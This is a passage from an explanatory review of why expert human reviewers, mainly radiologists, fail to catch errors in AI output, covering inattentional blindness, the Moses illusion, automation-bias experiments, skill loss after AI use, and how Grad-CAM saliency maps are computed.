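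| Kind of miss | Where the reader looked | Share of missed nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never near the nodule | 30% |
| Recognition error | At the nodule, but only briefly | 25% |
| Decision error | At the nodule for long enough to consider it, before dismissing it | 45% |

So the readers had looked at 70% of the nodules they missed. The exact shares are less reliable, because the experiment was small and researchers choose the time cut-off that separates recognition errors from decision errors (later studies often used about a second).

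Gaze also doesn't reveal what a reader was thinking. Someone whose eyes rest on a nodule for two seconds may be considering it or the rib in front of it. The nodule may also be too faint for anyone to recognise, so Manning, Ethell and Donovan, in *Detection or decision errors?*, measured how conspicuous each nodule was as well as where readers looked.

A reader who mistakes a nodule for a blood vessel doesn't see a mismatch with the draft, which lowers *d* in the escape-rate formula. A reader who suspects a nodule but isn't sure enough to contradict the draft lowers *o* instead, though the two readers' gaze recordings could be identical.

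### The gorilla in the lung scan

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while focusing on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watched a video and counted how often a team passed a basketball. About half of them didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT images for lung nodules. The last set included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, though more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it.

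Radiologists can miss something as odd as a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan. A reviewer may likewise miss an odd error in an AI's output, at least when looking for something else.

But the experiment is very artificial. Gorillas don't occur in lungs, nobody had asked the radiologists to look for one, and missing it would do a patient no harm. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of 14 papers, notes that a gorilla is a clean test because nobody expects it, but that this also makes it unlike the things doctors miss in practice.

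Some of the radiologists may also have seen something without reporting it. In laboratory experiments, *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found that people who denied noticing anything unusual could still do better than chance when asked about an unexpected object's position or colour. People in these experiments tend to answer "no" when they are unsure, so it is doubtful that everyone who misses a gorilla sees nothing at all. An error still gets through review, however, if the reviewer half-sees it and leaves it alone.

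Another experiment produced similar misses without a surprise object. *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness* describes people searching for a circle among rings that each had a small gap. They missed the circle 37% of the time. On the 33rd trial the gaps were larger, which should have made the circle easy to find, but 36% of people still missed it. Once they had seen the easier displays, they missed it only 5% of the time. They seem to have kept searching the way they had learned to on the harder displays.

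### A breast mass and a missing collarbone

In *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams et al., 2021), fifty radiologists searched seven chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed signs of a real disease, a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes. Sixty-six percent of the radiologists did not report the mass, and 30% did not report the lymph nodes. They may have missed the mass more often because it was outside the chest wall, while the nodules they were looking for were inside it.

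In a follow-up, another 30 radiologists looked for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass. The scan was the same, so its quality can't explain the first result. The follow-up was a lenient test, however, because the researchers gave these radiologists a list of possible findings that included both abnormalities in the study.

Hults and colleagues are not sure that this counts as inattentional blindness. Radiologists are supposed to report important findings that nobody asked about, so they may have been giving some attention to the rest of the scan. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* similarly notes that radiologists train to find such findings and may have search strategies for them. The objection matters to psychologists because divided attention and inattention may work differently. For anyone relying on the report, the objection makes the result worse,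 because the radiologists missed the mass even though looking beyond the nodules was part of their job.

In an older experiment, the radiologist James Potchen showed more than 100 radiologists 60 chest X-rays, one of which came from a patient with no left clavicle (collarbone). According to Jerome Groopman's *How Doctors Think* (2007), 60% of them failed to notice the missing bone. When Potchen told them that the X-rays came from annual physicals, 58% still missed it, but only 17% did when he told them that the X-rays were part of a search for cancer.

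A missing bone resembles an error that matches expectations more closely than a gorilla does, because it adds nothing strange to the image. A reader who assumes that the chest is normal will assume that it has two clavicles. When a draft report leaves out a finding, the omission is hard for a reviewer to notice for the same reasons.

Radiologists also miss abnormalities in this way outside such tests. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. In a routine reading, neuroradiologists missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

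### What expertise protects against

Experts are better than novices at finding what they are looking for. Drew's radiologists, for example, found more nodules than people without medical training did. It is much less clear whether expertise helps people notice things they don't expect. The table shows the share of people who noticed something unexpected in five experiments that Hults and colleagues describe.

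| Task | Unexpected thing | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find lung nodules on CT | Gorilla | 0% of 25 people without medical training | 17% of 24 radiologists |
| Assess simulated surgical patients | Gorilla's head in a chest X-ray | 7% of 152 residents | 4% of 547 anaesthesiologists |
| Watch a video of a cardiac arrest | Disconnected oxygen supply | 20% of 56 people with basic or no training | 30% of 43 experts |
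| Watch a video of an operation | Patient's head moving | 83% of 46 medical students | 42% of 31 anaesthesiologists |
| Carry out a simulated traffic stop | Gun on the dashboard | 42% of police trainees | 67% of experienced officers |

The police officers did best relative to novices, and a gun is what experience teaches an officer to look for. The anaesthesiologists in the fourth row did much worse than the students. They were probably concentrating on the patient's heart and breathing, as their work requires, while the students had less fixed ideas about what mattered.

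*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports a similar reversal among fingerprint analysts. They were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print, probably because they had learned to ignore marks that don't help to match prints. This habit is usually sensible, but it becomes a problem when the AI errs in a part of the image or report that experts have learned to skip.

Most of these groups were small, and only 34 of the 699 people in the largest experiment noticed the gorilla's head, so the results don't justify claiming that expertise generally makes inattentional blindness worse. But they make it unsafe to assume that a senior reviewer will notice errors outside the task at hand. In Williams and colleagues' study, neither experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss the breast mass.

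An institution can't easily solve this problem through hiring. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles that found little evidence of a link between standard tests of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects. They suggest adding a second reviewer with a different task or different expectations, to whom the missed object might be relevant.

### Why ordinary vision produces these misses

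Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue in *Normal blindness* that such misses follow from the way vision normally works. Jeremy Wolfe told his hospital's publication, BWH Clinical and Research News (2022), that the condition doesn't mean anything is wrong with a person's eyesight. People can't examine everything in view, so they select a few things. They can then miss something by stopping too soon or by demanding too much evidence, as in Wolfe's model of how readers search a mammogram.

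According to the same account, vision supplies rough information about the places people haven't examined, such as their overall texture, and people experience the most likely scene that fits it. So a radiologist who hasn't examined each clavicle may still have the impression of seeing two, because nearly every chest has two.

The theory has to be fairly general to cover gorillas, typing errors and overlooked motorcycles. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023), a reply to the paper, argues that "failing to see" covers several different failures. Someone may see a thing and forget it, see it but lack the confidence to report it, or perhaps see it without noticing it. Inattention may also blur it beyond recognition, or they may process it without becoming conscious of it. In the extreme case, they don't see it at all.

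What might help depends on why the reviewer failed to report the abnormality. Training or different incentives could make an under-confident reviewer speak up, but neither would make an unclear impression clearer. Forgetting needs other remedies. Nartker and colleagues describe a driving-simulator experiment in which some drivers looked at an approaching motorcycle but failed to report it. These failures were more common when drivers had moved their heads more between looking and reporting, which suggests that later information had displaced the motorcycle from memory. A reviewer who looks at a scan, reads a long draft and then decides whether to approve it could forget a detail in the same way.

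### The Moses illusion

None of the radiology experiments varied how closely a wrong item resembled the right one. Experiments on text have done this, beginning with *From Words to Meaning*, which Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson published in 1981. They asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. They made the mistake even after reading the question aloud, so they hadn't skipped the name.

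The illusion depends on how closely the wrong name resembles the right one. Hardly anyone accepts a question about the animals that Nixon took on the ark. Herre van Oostendorp and Sjaak de Mul found in *Moses Beats Adam* (1990) that people overlooked the wrong name more often when it was Moses than when it was Adam, who has less in common with Noah. Meredith Shafto and Donald MacKay found in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (2000) that people also overlooked a wrong name that resembled the right one only in sound, as in a question about Louis Armstrong's first words on the moon. The illusion was stronger when the names were alike in both sound and meaning. "Basilar ganglia" is close to the correct term in both ways.

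Even when the task, the reader and the reader's knowledge stay the same, the reader misses a substitute more often when it is closer to the expected answer. This is the most direct evidence that such closeness hides an error. A common explanation is that people compare what they read with what they remember and accept a match that is good enough. This habit is useful in conversation, where speakers often make slips and listeners still understand them.

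Expertise reduces the illusion but doesn't remove it. In *Expertise Effects in the Moses Illusion*, Allison Cantor and Elizabeth Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions that contained errors, such as one about the US state where the forty-niners were searching for oil (they were searching for gold), and told them to watch for errors. The students caught more errors in their own subject but still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined. A reviewer may therefore look at a highlighted phrase in an AI's draft without comparing it with what they know.

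In research on inattentional blindness, according to Hults and colleagues, people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles the things they are attending to. But resemblance can also hide an error that people are already attending to, as when readers accept the name "Moses" because it resembles the right answer. Reviewers can miss AI errors in both situations. A radiologist looking for nodules may never attend to a breast mass that the draft omits, and may read the draft's description of a nodule closely but accept a wrong detail that sounds right.

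The Moses illusion experiments used general knowledge questions, which readers could correct from memory. If a draft misdescribes a scan, the reviewer has to get the right answer from the image, and the experiments don't measure how often reviewers would fail at that.

### Opening the evidence and following the machine

An aid can also change what people notice. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons and trainees guided a camera to a target inside a model cadaver. Some had a display that drew the outlines of hidden structures, such as arteries, over the picture. They steered more accurately, but only one of 15 noticed at least one of a stray screw and an optic nerve in a dangerous position, compared with 12 of 17 people using an ordinary display. The effect did not appear in a later experiment in which surgeons watched a video instead of steering, so the work of using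 the aid may have caused it.

A suggested answer can strongly influence judgment even when the evidence is on the screen. In *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) gave radiologists a random number but presented it as another radiologist's estimate of how likely the next mammogram was to show cancer. The radiologists gave an initial estimate, looked at the mammogram and then gave a final estimate.

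Their final estimates distinguished cancers from healthy breasts no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46 in the first study and 0.48 in the second. The same radiologists in the second study scored 0.71 when they saw no number. More viewing time made no significant difference. Branch and colleagues conclude that the readers ignored the evidence in the mammogram when they had a number.

The result is startling, but it comes from a small pilot study. Each of the 27 radiologists judged only 12 mammograms, so the researchers had to pool the answers. Making the radiologists commit to an estimate before they saw the image may have strengthened the effect. The number also supposedly came from a colleague, whose opinion normally deserves some weight.

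In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch had participants supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid. When something broke, the aid named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, and the software recorded which ones they opened. After a series of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

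Some of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed. Others had opened the readings that contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Manzey and colleagues suggest that this second group may have understood the contradiction but decided the aid was more likely to be right, or may have paid so little attention to the readings that they never noticed it. The researchers compare the second possibility to looking without seeing. The first would lower *o* and the second would lower *d*. Too few people made the error to establish how common either is.

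Hospitals and companies that want proof of review often have only the kind of record that Manzey's software produced. It may show that a reviewer opened the scan, scrolled to the end or kept the window open for 40 seconds. Such a record is good evidence that nobody checked if a click is missing, but much weaker evidence that somebody did if the click is there. Longer viewing doesn't prove that the reviewer recognized what was on the scan, because the largest group of missed abnormalities in Kundel and Nodine's experiment were those that readers had looked at longest.

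Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer receives 100 wrong outputs, opens the evidence for 90 and corrects 54 of those 90. Of the 46 errors that escape, 36 have a record showing that the reviewer opened the evidence, so an auditor who looked only for missing clicks would find the other ten. If the company required reviewers to open the evidence every time, and they still corrected 60% of the outputs they opened, 40 errors would escape, each with a record of a completed check.

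## What experts do when the AI's answer is wrong

To find out how many AI errors reviewers correct, researchers give experts cases with known answers, make sure the AI gets some of them wrong, and count the wrong answers that remain. An expert working alone would also get some of these cases wrong, so the most informative experiments also have the same people judge the same cases without the AI. The difference between the two results estimates the harm done by the AI's mistakes.

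### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

One widely cited experiment lacks that comparison but shows how strongly a suggestion can affect a radiologist's judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

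| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the AI's suggestion was wrong, although even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on those cases could not tell the novices from the experts.

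Because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, we can't tell from the table how much of each gap comes from wrong suggestions lowering accuracy and how much from correct ones raising it. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have been right half the time, correct suggestions helped them about as much as wrong ones hurt them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* adds that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers in the study. Radiologists might take more care with real patients, but they would have fewer chances to learn that the system makes mistakes.

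### When the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. At least six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI system, which marked any region it scored 10 or higher on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. The AI missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

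| AI error | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Marked a healthy breast | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

With the AI, the typical reader missed about 61% of the cancers that the AI missed. The same reader would have missed roughly 29% of them without it, so the AI's error accounts for about half of these misses. The cancers were clearly visible to many of the readers, since they had found most of them six weeks earlier.

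The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Hall (2026) reports some of its limits in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The researchers tested only one company's software, and the readers had little experience working with AI. They always read the mammograms without AI first, so practice or familiarity may have affected the second round. The AI missed 35% of the cancers in the test set because the researchers had deliberately included many of its errors.

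Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (brief pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That is a drop of about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* says the visual search "contracted", and contrasts the study with one published a week later that suggested the opposite. But a slightly slower search can't easily explain so many missed cancers. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

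### Why silence may mislead more than a false alarm

Hall concludes that readers handled the false alarms well and that a scan without AI marks may be riskier. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. With a specificity of 39%, readers still wrongly recalled about 61% of the healthy women whose scans the AI had marked. They had wrongly recalled 79% of these women without the AI, so the scans misled both the readers and the software.

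Oddly, the AI's false alarms made readers less likely to recall healthy women. One explanation is that many of the marks had low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI had placed three marks, scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A reader who was worried about that breast could reasonably have taken a score of 35% as reassurance. If so, the readers who overruled the AI's false alarms were following its scores rather than resisting it.

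In both rows of the table, readers recalled fewer women with the AI than without it. A general reluctance to recall anyone would therefore explain part of the pattern. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw a similar shift when AI pulled readers towards its own threshold.

Still, there are good reasons to expect readers to find the AI harder to overrule when it marks nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that 6 in 1,000 women have cancer and that an AI marks 85% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy scans. A marked scan then has about a 1 in 40 chance of showing cancer, and an unmarked one about 1 in 885, compared with 1 in 167 without the AI. The formula for β in the section on image search implies that a reader should demand about five times as much evidence to recall a woman whose scan has no mark as they would without the AI. Demanding more evidence is sensible when the AI is good, but it also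 makes the AI's misses harder to catch.

Radiologists also get more practice with the AI's false alarms than with the cancers it misses. In this example, 39 of every 40 marks are false, so a radiologist dismisses them routinely. The AI misses less than one cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist may not learn of it for years. A mark also shows the radiologist where to look. To find a cancer that the AI missed, the radiologist has to search the whole breast, and AI support seems to discourage that. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), the eye-tracking study that the RSNA article described, radiologists with AI support spent less time looking outside the suspicious areas.

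Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors prioritize reducing misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms. The simplest way would be to lower the threshold for a mark, but more marks would also make readings longer. According to AuntMinnie, the median reading took 25 seconds when the AI made no marks and 34 seconds when it made four or more.

### False alarms and inexperienced readers

Other evidence shows that false alarms can also do harm, especially to novices. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested false alarms on brain scans. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery wall that can burst and cause dangerous bleeding.

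Nine radiologists each read 20 scans twice, with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had raised a false alarm on a harmless structure, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The researchers first showed the radiologists five correct examples to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. The table covers only the places where the AI gave a false alarm, with 30 ratings per group.

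| Radiologists | Rated "certainly no aneurysm", without AI | Rated "certainly no aneurysm", with AI | MRI follow-ups recommended, without AI | MRI follow-ups recommended, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Without the AI, all three groups were equally sure that these vessels were normal. The inexperienced radiologists could recognise a harmless loop, but they gave up a correct judgement when the AI disagreed with it. In the escape-rate formula, this looks like a drop in *o*, the willingness to act on what they had seen.

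They also had something to gain by listening to the AI. With its help, their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance. For a reader who misses almost a third of aneurysms, deferring to the software may be reasonable even though it leads to unnecessary scans. With only three people in each group, one unusual reader could also have changed the results substantially.

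The radiologists' comments suggest that *o* depends on more than confidence. Two said that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Many also assumed that the company had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. The experiment concentrated on false alarms, so it didn't test whether they were right to trust the software when it flagged nothing.

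### Errors in drafted text

Someone checking a mark on an image has one spot to judge, but someone checking a written draft has to judge many statements and notice any that are missing. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Errors escaped at least this often, since a physician could also edit other parts of a draft and leave the error in place.

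Physicians may treat AI drafts differently in their own practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. Frequent editing is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether they corrected facts or changed the tone.

A small pilot study in which radiologists worked from drafted CT reports found no significant rise in errors, but a study of that size could easily miss a substantial one. The interface also highlighted abnormal findings in the draft, which made them easier to check against the scan, but it could not highlight findings the draft omitted.

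Omissions seem to be common in AI-written notes. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed research on software that listens to consultations and writes notes on them. Reported rates suggest that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contain invented content, and that the notes omit something relevant from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The inventions were more often serious, as 44% could cause major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. O´Kane and colleagues note that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise that something is missing.

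The same review gives good evidence that checking can work. In notes produced by speech recognition, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many of these errors probably looked odd, because speech recognition often garbles a word in a way that spoils the sentence. But some errors sound normal. One system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from "at least 16 hours a day" to "at least ten minutes".

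### A wrong risk estimate and the treatment plan

A reviewer can also judge the evidence correctly and still make the wrong decision. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) studied both steps in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents read text-only descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation, and some estimates were deliberately wrong. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and then a plan, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later.

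| Residents | Right category, AI right | Right category, AI wrong | Right plan, AI right | Right plan, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 57.3% | 38.7% | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 88.0% | 85.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that the AI can mislead trainees about what to do even when they identify a lesion correctly. The idea is plausible, and early-stage residents' plans suffered more than their categories. But their categories also suffered, and the study scored the two answers separately, so its averages don't show how often a resident chose the right category and then the wrong plan for the same case.

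In cancer cases, early-stage residents chose the right plan 92% of the time when the AI was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Even when the AI was right, they chose the right category only 44% of the time, so many of their good plans may have come from the AI rather than from their own understanding of the case. Anyone who judged the residents by those plans would have thought them nearly ready to work alone.

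The early-stage residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones. Advanced residents gave the wrong ones a 1. So mild doubt about an AI's answer may not be enough to make a trainee overrule it.

### Does it matter that the error comes from an AI?

People might follow a wrong answer because it comes from a machine, or because it's the first answer they see. In Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos's *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a wrong grade that the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so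 the fair grade was 2.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points off.

| Proposed grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when it was labeled as the AI's than when it was labeled as a human's. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the correction was 0.30 points (22%) smaller. For the lenient grade, the label made no significant difference.

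The label had a modest effect compared with the remaining error. Teachers who believed that a colleague had set the grade were still between 1.4 and 1.9 points off on average, although they only had to count the correct answers. Every version included a proposed grade, so it isn't certain that the proposed 5 caused this, but it is hard to see why else teachers would stay so far from the obvious total. The errors can't have been hard to see, so most of the problem must be that teachers didn't bother to count or weren't willing to change the grade.

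Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label effect to teachers who saw the AI as competent. That explanation is shaky, because teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, and gave these ratings only after grading the exercise. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but a school has no reason to assume from them that its most enthusiastic AI users will be its best reviewers.

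*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar experiment with physicians, in which the same wrong advice did about equal harm whether it came from an AI or a human expert. It also describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The course didn't fully protect them from bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group for comparison.

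Wrong advice can mislead people even on a very easy task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells. With help from a biased AI, they made errors on patterns with a 40/60 split, where its advice was misleading, and almost none on the others. Most people in this kind of experiment know that the AI makes mistakes, but they don't necessarily catch each one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants who had received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, as did 81.6% of those who hadn't.

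### Reviewers who trusted the AI less than a colleague

The strongest counter-evidence comes from breast screening. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either an AI or another radiologist. The second readers could see the first reader's marks and accept, dismiss or add to them. For half the cases, the researchers also told them whether the first reader was an AI or a person.

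When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if the mistake was the AI's. They also corrected errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew who the first reader was, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. This is the opposite of what automation bias would produce, and the assignment was random. The radiologists had read a summary of the AI's performance and common failures beforehand, which may have helped.

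Second readers may have corrected the AI more often partly because its mistakes looked odder. The AI raised many false alarms that a radiologist would be unlikely to raise, including some on tissue where experts could later see nothing abnormal. The analysis allowed for whether the first reading was right but not for how obvious its mistakes were. The effect of revealing the first reader's identity is harder to explain this way, since that comparison is between cases with the same mix of errors.

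Even with the extra scrutiny, final decisions were right less often after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), mainly because the AI had raised more false alarms. Scepticism also led to mistakes. In 13 readings, second readers dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, but they never dismissed one that a colleague had marked.

In the same data, which combine AI and human first readers, second readers overturned 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). The difference is in the direction that Taib and colleagues' results would suggest, but it is small and the comparison is rough. A missed cancer is also likely to be a difficult one, which would make the second figure low even if the first reader had no influence on the second.

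### How plausible errors compare with odd ones

None of these experiments varied the plausibility of the wrong answer while keeping the case the same. Goulas and colleagues always used an error of three points, and suggest that future experiments should vary its size. In the study of radiology residents, the wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points and always fell in the wrong risk band, so none was close to correct. In Kim and colleagues' study, the false alarms all involved structures that can be mistaken for an aneurysm.

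Sossavi and colleagues' results come closest, because they show how often second readers corrected different kinds of AI false alarm. Calcifications are small calcium deposits in the breast. The larger ones, macrocalcifications, are usually harmless, while a mass is the most common sign of cancer.

| What the AI wrongly marked | Corrected | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Macrocalcification | 29 of 46 (63%) | 37% |
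| Microcalcification | 81 of 177 (46%) | 54% |
| Harmless mass | 9 of 42 (21%) | 79% |

Of the 121 masses the AI marked, 92 (76%) were cancers, while none of the 33 macrocalcifications it marked were. A mark on a harmless mass therefore looked like a correct one. Second readers let these marks through about twice as often as marks on macrocalcifications, as one would expect if plausible errors are harder to catch.

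This comparison is weak evidence on its own. Masses and calcifications differ in many ways, and a harmless mass may be harder to judge with or without an AI. The numbers are also small, and several of the corrections may concern the same mark seen by different readers. A direct test would show reviewers the same scan with one of two wrong drafts, one describing something typical of such scans and the other something strange, and compare how often reviewers accepted each one. The Moses illusion experiments did this with general knowledge questions. Until someone does it with expert reviewers and AI output, the claim that experts miss plausible errors more often rests mostly on those experiments and on indirect comparisons like this one.

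### Loss of unaided skill

All of these studies tested reviewers while they could see the AI's answer. Using AI regularly might also make people worse at the task, which would leave them less able to catch the AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that tested this directly in clinicians.

In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies in four Polish centres. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that flags possible adenomas on the screen, but doctors still did some procedures without it. The researchers compared those unaided procedures with the ones from the three months before the AI was introduced.

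| | Before the AI arrived | After the AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so they weren't trainees who had never learned to work alone. After adjustment for other differences, exposure to AI was still associated with lower odds of finding an adenoma (odds ratio 0.69).

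But the study was not randomised. The patients whom doctors examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, and something else may have changed over the same months. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for the software to flag something and searched less actively when it was off. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it has the same effect on patients examined in the meantime.

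A clinic that always has the AI switched on might still benefit overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with similar software and 40.4% without it. The lost skill would matter when the software was unavailable or missed something.

In Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers who had seldom used AI did much worse on the cancers it missed, so years of reliance can't have caused the drop. If regular use also weakens unaided detection, reviewers who have worked with an AI for years could miss even more of its errors. To test this, a screening programme would have to measure its readers' unaided performance before introducing the AI and at intervals afterwards.

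## Whether explanations and saliency maps help reviewers

Many developers hope that people will judge an AI's answers better if they can see what the answers are based on. For example, if the software flags a breast as suspicious because of a fold of skin, a radiologist who can see that will dismiss the warning. In medical imaging, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap over the image that shows which regions most influenced the model's output.

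### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

One of the most widely used methods is gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, as Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues explain in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026), a systematic review. It works on convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter in the last such layer responds to a pattern the network has learned, and its responses form a coarse grid called a feature map. The software then makes the heatmap in four steps:

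1. Choose the answer to explain, such as "suspicious", and take the network's score for it, *y*.
2. For each feature map *A*ₖ, calculate how much *y* would change if the response in each cell rose slightly, and average this over all *Z* cells. The average is the map's weight, *α*ₖ.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and set any negative sums to zero.
4. Stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

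In symbols, for the cell in row *i* and column *j*:

**αₖ = (1 ÷ Z) · Σ ∂y ÷ ∂Aₖ(i, j)**

**heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))**

Suppose one filter responds to dense round patches and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to fatty tissue and has a weight of −0.2. In a cell over a dense lump, where the responses are 4 and 1, the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. In a fatty cell, where the responses are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, which becomes zero, so the lump appears bright on the map and the fat appears dark.

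A saliency map would highlight a lump just as brightly if it were a harmless cyst that activated the same filters. The calculation doesn't use the patient's actual diagnosis, so the map shows which parts of the image the network's score was sensitive to, not whether its reading is correct.

The map is also blurry. A common network design reduces an image of 224 × 224 pixels to a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. The last step stretches this grid and produces smooth colours, which can make the map look much more precise than it is.

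### Pointing at the right place

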